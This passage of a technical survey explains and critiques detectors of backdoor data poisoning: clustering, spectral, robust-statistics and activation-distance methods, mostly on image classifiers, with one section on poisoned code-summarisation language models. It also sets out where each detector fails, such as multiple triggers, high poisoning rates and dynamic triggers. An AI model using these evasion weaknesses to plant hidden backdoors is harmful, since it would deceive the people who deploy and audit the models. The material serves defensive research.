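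J* = |J − median(J)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

SCAn flags a class as poisoned when *J** exceeds *e*², or about 7.39.

Tang and colleagues compared how well SCAn and Activation Clustering identify poisoned classes, using 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign models for each type of attack. They set the thresholds to catch 95% of the poisoned classes. Neither detector flagged any clean class under an ordinary attack, but under TaCT, Activation Clustering flagged 77.5% of the clean classes and SCAn flagged 0.15%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 21.1% and 0%, although the variation within classes is less obviously similar for birds and trucks than for faces.

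Tang and colleagues usually used a trusted set of clean images equal to 10% of the dataset, but SCAn still identified the target class with 0.3%. It also worked when up to 17% of the trusted images in each class were poisoned. The researchers tried to defeat the detector by adjusting the trigger to lower *J**. After 10,000 rounds of poisoning, retraining and measuring, which took a month on two graphics processors, *J** had not meaningfully fallen.

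SCAn compares classes with one another, so it needs most of them to be clean. An attacker who uses several triggers with different targets can raise *J* for many classes, so no class stands out. With a trusted set of 1% of the data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers. An all-to-all attack should be even harder to detect, because it leaves no clean classes to set the median.

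Guo and colleagues also found that SCAn removed only 20.7% of the poisoned images on MNIST when these made up 2.5% of the target class. When they made up 55%, it removed every clean image in the class and almost none of the poisoned ones, because it treats the smaller group as poisoned. SCAn also performed poorly in their tests against warping triggers, which alter each image differently and may give the poisoned group its own kind of variation. With representations of 9,216 numbers, it ran for more than seven days on a desktop computer.

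### Dropping the two-cluster assumption

A clean class may form several natural groups, and an attacker may use several triggers. Some detectors therefore estimate the number of clusters from the data and then test how each cluster affects the network's predictions.

Xiang and colleagues introduced one such method, cluster impurity, in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*. The defender fits a Gaussian mixture to each class, which describes the representations as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, shape and weight. More clouds always fit better, so the method chooses their number with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each parameter. For a mixture with *p* parameters and maximum likelihood *L* on *n* samples,

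BIC = p ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

and the mixture with the lowest value wins. The defender then blurs each training image slightly and classifies it again with the same network. If blurring destroys the trigger, a patched plane changes from "bird" back to "plane", whereas a real bird remains a bird. The impurity of a cloud is the share of its images whose predicted label changes, and the defender deletes clouds with high impurity.

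This test needs no trusted set and does not assume that poisoned samples are a minority. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review by the same researchers, reports that on MNIST the criterion gave one cloud for a clean class and two for a poisoned one. In one experiment, only one of the 18 clouds across all the mixtures had high impurity, and it came from the attacked class.

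The method fails if the criterion never separates the poison from the clean images. Xiang and colleagues tested it on their two CIFAR-10 networks, whose last blocks have 512 and 64 filters. On the 512-filter network, the criterion chose a single cloud for every class, and the method detected none of the 18 attacks. This happened because the criterion penalises extra parameters, and in 512 dimensions a second cloud adds about 132,000 of them, mostly to describe its shape. For a class of 5,500 images, the second cloud would have to improve the fit enough to offset a penalty of more than 1.1 million. In 64 dimensions, a second cloud adds about 2,100 parameters, and the penalty is roughly 18,000.

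On the compact network, the method removed at least 90% of the poisoned images in 15 of the 18 attacks. Activation Clustering, by contrast, worked better on the wide network. Even when Xiang and colleagues supplied the target class, it removed 79% to 99% of the poisoned images with the wide network, but 23% to 96% with the compact one. The attacks were the same, so much of the difference came from the defender's choice of architecture.

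The method also works only on triggers that blurring can destroy without changing the rest of the image. In MNIST tests by Guo and colleagues, cluster impurity reached an average AUROC of 0.964 against a small patch in a dirty-label attack, but 0.178 against a smooth brightness ramp, which survives blurring. It scored 0.488 against a clean-label version of the patch attack. Removing the trigger from a correctly labelled image leaves an image of the same class, so the prediction should not change.

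Guo and colleagues designed CCA-UD to avoid these restrictions. They first reduce the representations of each class to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. They then group the points by density with DBSCAN. A point is a "core" point if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a distance of 0.8 of it. Clusters grow by linking core points to their neighbours, and CCA-UD treats any points left outside the clusters as poisoned. A small dense group can form its own cluster however large the rest of the class is, which removes the imbalance problem of k-means.

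To test a cluster, CCA-UD returns to the full representation and asks whether the cluster carries a feature that can push other images into the class. For a cluster *C* of images labelled "bird", it computes the difference between the cluster's mean and that of trusted birds:

β = mean of f(x) over C − mean of f(x) over trusted birds

CCA-UD adds β to the representation of every trusted image that is not a bird, sets any negative values to zero, and lets the remaining layers classify the result. If the cluster contains ordinary birds in flight, β describes a small difference between birds and should change few predictions. If it contains patched images, β includes the effect of the patch, and the model should classify planes, cats and trucks as birds. CCA-UD deletes the cluster when the share of changed predictions exceeds a threshold. The defender uses the trusted images to set this threshold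 so that about 5% of clean samples are lost.

The same reasoning applies to clean-label attacks, where subtracting the mean activation of ordinary birds leaves mainly the trigger. It also allows for several benign clusters, because a cluster must both be distinct and change predictions to count as poisoned.

The table shows AUROC on MNIST for a dirty-label attack with a 3×3-pixel patch. Guo and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the target class.

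| Poisoned share of the target class | Activation Clustering | Cluster impurity | SCAn | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.876 | 0.810 | 0.949 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0.964 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 0.953 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

The collapse in the last row affects only the two methods that treat the smaller cluster as poisoned. They still separate clean examples from poisoned ones, but they label the clean group as poisoned.

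On CIFAR-10, CCA-UD removed an average of 99.6% of the poisoned images and 0.2% of the clean images in the target class, across an ordinary patch, a source-specific patch and a warping trigger. SCAn removed 77.5% of the poisoned images and 0.1% of the clean ones. The source-specific test was probably easier than TaCT, because Guo and colleagues don't describe any cover images for it. Even Activation Clustering did well on that test once poisoned images made up 18.6% of the class.

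CCA-UD needs trusted examples from every class. On MNIST, it also deleted about 5% of the images in clean datasets, as its threshold allows. In the dirty-label tests, its elimination rate fell to between 87% and 91% when the smallest shares of the data were poisoned. Guo and colleagues did not test all-to-all attacks, and a test that looks for a push towards one label might not detect the triggers used in those attacks.

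### FLARE and clustering across all layers

The methods described so far cluster each class separately and usually use activations from one late layer. FLARE, from Hou and colleagues, clusters the entire dataset at once and uses every hidden layer, because some attacks are easiest to detect in earlier layers.

A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each a grid showing how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. FLARE reduces each map to one number, the least typical value in it. To make layers comparable, it uses the mean μ and variance σ² stored by batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training. It replaces each activation *a* with its probability density under the corresponding bell curve:

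â = exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

Unusually large or small activations receive low values, so the minimum over the map captures either kind of anomaly. FLARE joins the minima from all maps in all layers into one long vector per training sample and compresses it with UMAP.

FLARE then applies HDBSCAN, a hierarchical relative of DBSCAN. Instead of fixing one density, this algorithm gradually raises the density that a cluster must have, and records when clusters appear and break up. If a cluster appears at density level λ_start and divides at λ_end, FLARE defines its stability as

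κ = λ_end − λ_start

Poisoned samples share a trigger, so Hou and colleagues expect them to form a compact cluster that stays together across a wide range of densities. Clusters of clean images should break up sooner because the images vary more.

Late layers separate images by class, so a clean class can look like a stable cluster of its own and be mistaken for poisoned data. FLARE therefore discards layers one at a time from the end of the network until the larger cluster is stable enough, which suggests that clean images from different classes now lie together. It divides the data into two clusters and deletes the more stable one, whatever its size. In a test with an attack that uses correctly labelled cover samples, FLARE wrongly removed 20.15% of the clean images without this layer selection and none with it.

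Hou and colleagues tested FLARE on CIFAR-10 against 22 attacks, which combined eight kinds of trigger with up to three labelling schemes and poisoned 10% of the training set. FLARE removed more than 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of the attacks and 80.5% in the other, an untargeted version of WaNet. FLARE never removed more than 0.27% of the clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it removed between 93.7% and 100% of the poisoned images in ten attacks.

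Activation Clustering, one of the baselines, removed at least 90% of the poisoned images in six of the eight single-target attacks on CIFAR-10. In the 14 all-to-all and untargeted attacks, it removed less than 1% of the poisoned images and about 10% of the clean ones. In nearly all of these 14 cases, the retrained network's accuracy fell by roughly ten percentage points, the drop expected from losing an entire class. The labelling scheme alone cannot explain these failures, because Bryant Chen and colleagues had obtained almost perfect results with all-to-all labels on MNIST.

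The two single-target failures also need careful interpretation. One was a clean-label attack, which at this poisoning rate would alter the entire target class and leave no clean group for Activation Clustering to find. The undefended network's accuracy was 84%, against 94% for a clean network, which supports this explanation. The other was Blended, where the results conflict because the detector removed none of the poisoned images, yet the ASR after retraining was 0%.

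The high poisoning rate distorts the Tiny-ImageNet comparison even more. A single-target attack adds 10,000 poisoned images to a class of about 500, so poisoned images become the majority, which some of the methods were not designed to handle. However, FLARE's results do not depend on such high rates. It still removed nearly all the poisoned images in five CIFAR-10 attacks when only 2% of the training set was poisoned. In an adaptive attack designed to reduce latent separation, it removed 92.1% of the poisoned images, with a sacrifice rate of 1.05%.

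FLARE adds little computation if the defender would train a network anyway. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1,365 seconds, and extracting and clustering the activations took another 180.

FLARE's weak point is that it always deletes one of its two final clusters, even when the data is clean. The deleted cluster held only 0.01% of the images in clean CIFAR-10 data, but 2.89% in clean Tiny-ImageNet data. The stability threshold used to select layers also matters. Values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked in all five attacks that Hou and colleagues examined. At 0.04, FLARE wrongly removed 33.9% of the clean images in the clean-label attack, and at 0.05 it removed 40.7% in an all-to-all attack. A defender who does not know the attack has no poisoned examples to check the threshold against. FLARE also aligns layers using statistics from batch normalisation, which most language models and vision transformers lack,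 so it would need a different method for them.

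## Finding poisoned training data by spectral analysis

Spectral detectors look for one direction in feature space along which a class varies unusually, and rank every sample in the class by how far out it lies along that direction. Clustering detectors divide the class into groups instead. Tran and colleagues introduced the spectral approach as Spectral Signatures. Two later detectors, SPECTRE and PiDAn, change how the defender finds the direction.

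### Spectral Signatures

The defender trains a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way and then takes each class in turn:

1. Collect the representations *r₁, …, rₙ* of all samples with that label, and subtract their mean *r̄*.
2. Find the unit vector *v* along which the centred representations vary most.
3. Score each sample by its squared position along *v*.
4. Delete the 1.5*E* samples with the highest scores, where *E* is an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples.

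The defender then trains a new network from scratch on what remains. In symbols,

v = the unit vector u that maximises Σᵢ (u · (rᵢ − r̄))²

τᵢ = (v · (rᵢ − r̄))²

The vector *v* is the first principal component of the class's representations, or equivalently the top singular vector of the matrix of centred representations. The score is squared because the poisoned samples could lie in either direction along *v*.

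Tran and colleagues checked that poisoned data changes the singular values. When they added backdoored plane images to the bird class, the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. When they added backdoored car images to the cat class, the largest rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

They then tested the whole procedure on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the clean target class. With a ResNet, the deletion step left 57 poisoned images in the worst case, at most 24 in any other, and often none. After retraining, the ASR was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a network trained on clean data. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied class of "pets" and poisoned it with cars, and the method removed every poisoned image.

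The deletion step discards many clean images because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose, and so deletes samples from all of them. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, the defender deletes 375 images from each of ten classes. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean. Losing them usually does little harm, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 94% in these experiments.

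The limit *E* causes more trouble because a real defender has to guess it. If the guess is too low, poisoned samples remain however well the method ranks them. If it is too high, the defender discards more clean data, and the method deletes samples even from an unpoisoned dataset.

### When the top direction exposes the poison

The top direction *v* is useful only if it points roughly from the clean samples towards the poisoned ones. Let *e* be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the mean representations of the poisoned and clean samples. The covariance matrix of the whole class is then

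Σ_class = (1 − e)Σ_clean + eΣ_poisoned + e(1 − e)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the variation within each group. The last comes only from the difference between the groups' means, and it adds *e*(1 − *e*)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line between them. If this addition is large enough, the class varies most in roughly that direction, so *v* is close to it.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works under the following condition. Suppose *e* is below one half and neither group has a natural variance above σ² in any direction. Then it is sufficient that

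‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/e

Under this condition, a cutoff on distance from the class mean along *v* nearly separates the clean samples from the poisoned ones. The fraction of clean samples beyond the cutoff is less than *e*, and so is the fraction of poisoned samples that fall short of it.

The proof first uses the covariance formula to show that *v* must capture at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², since a direction that captured less would have too little variance to be the direction of greatest variance. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many samples of any distribution can lie far from its mean, to show that few samples from either group can cross the gap.

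A small example shows how the outcome depends on the poisoned share. Suppose the representations have just two axes. The clean samples have variance 1 along the first axis and variance 2 along the second, perhaps because bird photographs differ more in lighting than in whatever the first axis records. The poisoned samples vary in the same way, but the trigger shifts them by 6 along the first axis. The variance of the whole class along this "shift axis" is

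1 + e(1 − e) × 36

and along the "natural axis" it remains 2.

| Poisoned share of the class | Variance along the shift axis | Variance along the natural axis | Top direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.71 | 2 | Shift axis | The method finds the poison |
| 1% | 1.36 | 2 | Natural axis | The method misses the poison |

When 5% of a class is poisoned, the class mean lies 0.3 from the clean mean, so a typical poisoned sample lies 5.7 from the class mean and scores about 32. The average clean sample scores about 1.1. In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned samples, deleting the 375 highest-scoring samples would remove nearly all the poison if both groups followed a bell curve.

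At a poisoned share of 1%, the poisoned samples are just as far from the clean ones, but the method ranks the class along the natural axis, where the two groups look the same. On average, fewer than one of the 75 samples it deletes is poisoned. Above a share of about 2.9%, the method instead ranks the class along the axis that separates the two groups.

The condition in the proof is much stricter than this. With σ² = 2 and *e* = 5%, it requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 240, but in the example it is only 36. The proof has to cover groups of any shape and the worst arrangement of their natural variance, so the method may still work when the condition does not hold.

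### Scoring along several directions

In the 1% example, the evidence of the attack is still present, but in the second direction. A defender could therefore score samples along the top *k* directions instead of one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that summarize Python code in one sentence. The attacker hid a trigger in the code, such as a statement that never runs, and trained the model to respond with a fixed sentence about loading safely from the disk.

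The experiments tested 28 configurations of the defence against nine attacks, one for each combination of three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10% of the training set). Without a defence, every attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The table gives the average ASR after cleaning and retraining.

| Poisoning rate (whole training set) | One to three directions | Ten to fifty directions |
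|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The result at 1% fits the worked example, in which natural variation masks a small amount of poison. Le and colleagues conclude that fewer directions work better at the higher rates, but most configurations failed at those rates, and the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

Earlier work on code models usually used ten directions and deleted 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned. In five of the nine attacks, another configuration achieved a lower ASR. The largest drop was from 100% to 4.3%, for a 5% poisoning rate and a trigger that varied from sample to sample. However, the researchers picked the best configuration by measuring the ASR of each retrained model, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do.

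The comparison also shows that the elimination rate poorly predicts which configuration will work. Across all settings, its rank correlation with a successful defence was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. Both measures require knowing which samples are poisoned, so they are more useful to researchers than to defenders.

### SPECTRE

Adding directions also adds natural variation to the score. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, proposed removing the natural variation first. If the defender knew the mean μ and covariance Σ of the clean samples, they could rescale every representation *h* as

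h̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

This step, called whitening, gives the clean samples a variance of 1 in every direction, so any variance above 1 must come from poisoned samples.

In the 1% example, whitening divides positions along the natural axis by √2, which lowers the variance there from 2 to 1. The clean samples already have a variance of 1 along the shift axis, so the variance of the full class there stays at 1.36. The shift axis is now the top direction, and the poisoned samples lie about 6 standard deviations from the clean ones.

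The defender has only the mixed class, whose ordinary covariance is unsuitable for whitening. In the example, the mixed class has variance 2 along the natural axis and 1.36 along the shift axis, so whitening with its covariance would set both to 1 and erase the difference the defender is looking for. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, which estimate the properties of the clean majority even when a small share of the samples is corrupted.

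The estimator filters the data repeatedly. It first replaces the samples with differences between pairs of them, which cancels the unknown mean. It then computes the covariance of these differences and searches for a quadratic function of them that varies more than it would for a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. If it finds one, it deletes the differences that give the function its most extreme values and starts again. Once it finds no such function, it uses the covariance to whiten the data and estimates the mean with a similar filter.

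### Scoring the whitened samples

After whitening, the defender can score each sample by its squared length, which treats all directions equally, or by its squared position along the top direction, as in Spectral Signatures. Hayase and colleagues found that each choice can fail. Scoring by the top direction worked well when the poison was weak and stood out along one direction. In a stronger attack, the poisoned samples varied widely along many directions, and the top direction was 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned means. Ranking by the top direction left 118 of 500 poisoned images in the data, while ranking by length left three.

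SPECTRE uses a compromise adapted from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. Let Σ̃ be the covariance of the whitened class, ‖Σ̃‖ its largest variance in any direction, and *I* the identity matrix. The score of a sample is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

The matrix *Q* gives each direction a weight that grows exponentially with its excess variance. With α = 0, all weights are equal and the score is the squared length divided by the number of dimensions. As α approaches infinity, only the direction with the most excess variance affects the score. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout. In the 1% example, the natural axis has no excess variance and gets a weight of e⁰ = 1, while the shift axis gets e⁴, or about 55. A direction with half the shift axis's excess variance would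 get e², or about 7.

The robust estimator needs far more samples than a class usually contains. Its guarantee requires a number of samples of the order of *d*²/*e*² for *d* dimensions. The CIFAR-10 representations in these experiments had 4,096 dimensions, so at *e* = 5% the guarantee requires several billion samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, while each class has 5,000. SPECTRE therefore first projects the class onto its top *k* directions. If *k* is too small, the projection can discard the shift axis, and if it is too large, there are too few samples to estimate the covariance accurately.

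To choose *k*, the defender runs the whole procedure for each candidate value, deletes the suspicious samples, and whitens the full class with the covariance of the samples that remain. If the deletions were correct, the deleted samples now look extreme, so the defender keeps the *k* with the highest average score. Across the attacks, this rule removed 98.2% of the poisoned images on average and 87.1% in the worst case. With *k* fixed at 20 or 100, the worst cases were 0% and 4%. The defender also takes the class with the highest average score to be the target class, which was correct in every attack with an ASR above 33%.

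### How well SPECTRE works and what it assumes

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10, mostly using poisoned images of trucks relabelled as deer. They strengthened some attacks by splitting the poisoned images into two or three groups and giving each group its own mark. At test time, the attacker applies all the marks together. Each group's representations shift in a different direction, so no single direction captures all the poison. The clean-label attacks in the table make deer images harder to recognise, either by perturbing them or by blending them with a generative model, and then add a patch.

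| Attack | Poisoned images | ASR without a defence | Removed by Spectral Signatures | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 122 |
| Three groups, one pixel each | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 486 |
| Periodic signal | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 493 |
| Clean-label, perturbed | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 250 |
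| Clean-label, blended | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 250 |

SPECTRE lowered the ASR to 0.4% or less in all the pixel and periodic attacks with at least 125 poisoned images. Spectral Signatures failed much as expected from the worked example. As the number of images poisoned with a single pixel fell from 500 to 125, its elimination rate dropped from 94% to zero, although the attack still succeeded on most test images. Hayase and colleagues found that the shift in these cases lay in directions where the class varied little.

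Experiments also confirmed that the robust step matters. Of 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the procedure removed none without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it used the robust covariance.

SPECTRE was less reliable on nine other pairs of source and target class. It still removed nearly all the poisoned images when the trigger was a single pixel. When 125 poisoned images were divided among three trigger pixels, it removed fewer than half in five of the nine pairs, and none for deer relabelled as cars or frogs relabelled as birds. With 500 such images of planes relabelled as trucks, it removed 374, and the retrained network still had an ASR of 57.6%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer.

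*SPECTRE* also supplies the method with the true number of poisoned images. The robust estimator, the choice of *k* and the deletion step all use this number. The experiments show that deleting somewhat more images than necessary does little harm to detection, but they do not test giving the estimator the wrong number as well.

The guarantee also assumes that clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution. Even with *k* = 20, it would require about 160,000 samples at *e* = 5%, again ignoring constants, so the good results on classes of 5,000 are empirical and not covered by the guarantee. The method always selects one class and deletes samples from it, so it is not suited to attacks with several target classes or to clean datasets.

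*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tests SPECTRE in a harder setting, where the training data has been compressed into a small synthetic set and a backdoor planted during the compression. SPECTRE separated clean from backdoored samples on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though it was given the target class. SPECTRE estimates a covariance matrix, and the synthetic set may contain too few samples for that.

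### PiDAn and the size of the removal budget

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, presented a detector that does not require the number of poisoned samples as an input. They assume that clean and poisoned representations lie close to different low-dimensional subspaces, and that most of the variation in the class comes from the clean samples. The defender scales the representations to unit length, centres them using trusted images, and finds the leading directions *P* that together account for 95% of the variance. These directions should mostly describe clean variation, so the defender removes them and examines what remains.

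Let *X* be the matrix with one column per sample. PiDAn gives each sample a weight, collects the weights in a vector *a* of length 1, and chooses them to maximise

‖(I − PPᵀ)Xa‖²

Samples that *P* describes well contribute little to this quantity and receive weights near zero, while samples that share some other feature reinforce one another. The solution is the top eigenvector of a matrix, so PiDAn is a spectral method applied to what remains after the strongest directions are removed. In the 1% example, removing the top direction would remove the natural axis and leave the shift axis. At 5%, it would remove the shift axis, which carries the evidence of poisoning, so the method relies on the poison not dominating the class.

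The defender then checks whether the weights of each class fit one bell curve or two. If using two curves improves the fit much more for one class than for the others, the defender splits that class's weights with k-means and deletes the smaller group.

Wang and colleagues tested PiDAn on 20 ImageNet classes and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The attacks were BadNets, TaCT and the hidden-trigger attack, a clean-label attack whose poisoned images contain no visible trigger. PiDAn found 95–98.5% of the poisoned samples in the affected classes. It also removed 3–4% of the clean images in those classes on ImageNet and 12–13% on GTSRB. After retraining, the ASR was between 0% and 13.2%.

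These attacks used a lot of poison, with 400 poisoned images and 800 clean ones in the ImageNet target class. When the number of poisoned images fell to 5% of the clean ones, PiDAn's test statistic dropped below its detection threshold, although the attacks still succeeded 65% of the time on ImageNet and 80% on GTSRB. PiDAn also needs trusted images. Under TaCT, it detected 98% of the affected ImageNet classes when the number of trusted images was 10% of the clean training images in a class, but only about 65% when it was 0.2%.

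Wang and colleagues also retested Spectral Signatures on ten pairs of ImageNet classes and three pairs of traffic-sign classes from GTSRB, deleting the 15% of samples with the highest scores. This removed between 0 and 174 of the 400 poisoned images on ImageNet, with an average of 25%, and between 23 and 215 of the 800 on GTSRB, with an average of 14%. The retrained networks still had attack success rates between 55% and 97%.

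The deletion budget explains part of this failure. The ImageNet target class held 1,200 images, so a 15% budget removed 180, and even a perfect ranking would have caught only 45% of the 400 poisoned images. In the best pair, 174 of the 180 deleted images were poisoned, so the ranking was almost perfect but the defender deleted too few images. Under the rule of deleting 1.5 times the number of poisoned images, the defender would have deleted 600, half of the class.

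In other pairs the ranking itself failed. In two of them, the method found fewer poisoned images than the 60 or so that a random choice of 180 images would have included. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* gives clearer evidence on this point because its budget was large enough to cover all the poisoned images, yet Spectral Signatures found just under half of them even in the most favourable pair of classes.

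### Fusing spectral scores with clustering

Spectral ranking and clustering use the same representations in different ways, so one might catch what the other misses. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, September 2026) tested a combination of the two on medical images.

The spectral half converts each sample's score to a percentile rank *s* within its class, from 0 to 1. The clustering half follows Activation Clustering, with PCA in place of ICA. It flags the smaller of two clusters (*f* = 1) if that cluster holds at most 35% of the class, and otherwise flags nothing (*f* = 0). The fused score is the average of the two:

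g = ½s + ½f

Tamang also tried a stricter agreement rule, which flags a sample only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top tenth of its class.

The medical dataset was PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia" in its training set. CIFAR-10 was the comparison dataset. Tamang stamped a 3×3 white square on images from outside the target class, relabelled them, and trained a small residual network. The table shows averages over five runs per setting, each with a different random seed.

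| Dataset | Poisoning rate (whole training set) | Poisoned share of the target class | ASR | Spectral AUROC | Clustering elimination rate | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
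| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, fusion beat the spectral score at every poisoning rate, but the percentile ranks exaggerate the gain. With percentile ranks, the clean class also has samples in its top tenth, and these are ranked against the poisoned ones when Tamang calculates AUROC over the whole dataset. At the 5% rate, a detector that ranked every poisoned image above every clean one in the target class would score only 0.941. The spectral detector scored 0.940, so its ranking within the target class was close to perfect.

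Fusion offered no clear advantage over clustering alone. At the 10% rate, clustering caught 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays with no false alarms in any of the five runs. Treated as a yes-or-no detector, clustering has an AUROC of about 0.998, slightly higher than fusion's.

The agreement rule made detection worse in the one run for which Tamang compares the two rules in detail. Clustering alone flagged all 235 poisoned X-rays and no clean ones. Requiring agreement kept precision at 100% but caught only 145 of the poisoned images, or 61.7%. The rule could not have caught more, because the target class contained 1,449 images and its top tenth had room for only 145. At the 10% poisoning rate, the same cutoff would limit the rule to about 36% of the poisoned images. A stricter rule might be worthwhile where clustering raises false alarms, as it did on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, where it flagged 3.5%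 and 3.0% of the images in two of the five runs and none in the other three.

At the highest poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, both detectors failed while the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. Half of the images in the target class were poisoned, well above the 35% limit on the size of a suspicious cluster. Tamang confirmed that the clustering detector flagged none of the 50,000 images in any run, and suggests that this limit was the reason. The fused score therefore contained only the spectral score and could do no better than it.

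Tamang does not explain the spectral failure, but the scoring formula suggests a cause. If the clean and poisoned means are a distance *D* apart and the poisoned share is *e*, the poisoned samples lie on average (1 − *e*)*D* from the class mean and the clean samples *eD*. In the worked example, where *D* is 6, these distances are 5.7 and 0.3 when 5% of the class is poisoned, but 4 and 2 when a third is. At one half, both are 3. The top direction then points straight from the clean samples to the poisoned ones, but squaring the positions gives both groups the same typical score.

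A defender with trusted images could break this tie by measuring distances from the mean of those images instead of the class mean. The clean samples would then lie around 0 and the poisoned ones around 6. SPECTRE's robust mean would not help, because estimating it requires a clean majority, which this class lacks.

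## Checking single inputs against the activations of trusted data

Someone who downloads a finished classifier has no training set to cluster or rank. They can still collect some trusted images, record their activations, and check whether each new input produces similar ones. Most such detectors compare the input with trusted images of the predicted class. If the model labels a patched plane "bird", the defender compares the plane's activations with those of trusted bird images.

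Whether clustering and spectral methods work often depends on how much of the target class is poisoned. This share does not directly affect a detector that compares single inputs with trusted data, because the trusted data contains no poison. Such a detector can flag the first triggered input it receives if the trigger moves the activations outside their normal range.

### Mahalanobis distance

A simple way to measure such a departure is the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses distance in units of normal variation. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the standard version, which researchers developed to recognise images unlike those in the training set. The defender computes the mean representation μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The distance from an input *x* to class *c* is

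d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the detector rejects the input if even the nearest class is too far away. A backdoor detector can use the distance to the predicted class instead.

In the two-axis example used for the spectral methods, clean images have a variance of 1 along the shift axis and 2 along the natural axis, and the trigger shifts an image by 6 along the shift axis. Clean images have an average distance of 2, with each axis contributing 1, and the trigger adds 36. A shift of the same size along the natural axis would add only 18, because clean images vary more in that direction.

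A small trusted set makes Σ hard to estimate. Suppose the representation has 512 dimensions and the defender has 30 trusted images in each of ten classes. Once the class means are subtracted, these 300 images span at most 290 directions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse. The defender has to blend it with a simpler matrix or reduce the number of dimensions before inverting it. Müller and Hein avoid the problem by using the whole ImageNet training set, which has more than a million images.

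The formula also assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution and that every class varies in the same way. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate both assumptions. In one vision transformer, the lengths of the representations varied far more than a Gaussian model allows, and images with short representations received low distances whether or not they were familiar. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones. With another transformer, which was slightly less accurate as a classifier, it accepted 31.3%.

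Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each representation by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

f̂(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

In the first transformer, this halved the mismatch between the variation within individual classes and the shared covariance. Detection improved consistently across 44 ImageNet models.

Those experiments used unfamiliar images and no backdoors. Normalisation should help against a trigger that produces short representations, which the ordinary distance tends to overlook. It would hurt if the trigger mainly lengthened the representation without changing its direction, because dividing by the length removes that evidence.

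### Beatrix and dynamic triggers

SCAn can also check inputs as they arrive. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, showed that SCAn's test amounts to a Mahalanobis distance between the clean and poisoned groups, weighted by the share of poisoned samples. It therefore has to see roughly 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more, and by then an attacker could have got past a face-recognition lock dozens of times.

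Ma and colleagues focused mainly on dynamic triggers, which differ between inputs. In the attack they used for most tests, a second network generates a trigger for each image, and that trigger rarely works on other images. When they plotted the target class on CIFAR-10, clean and triggered representations formed separate groups under a fixed trigger but mixed under a dynamic one. Their detector, Beatrix, therefore examines how the channels of a layer vary together.

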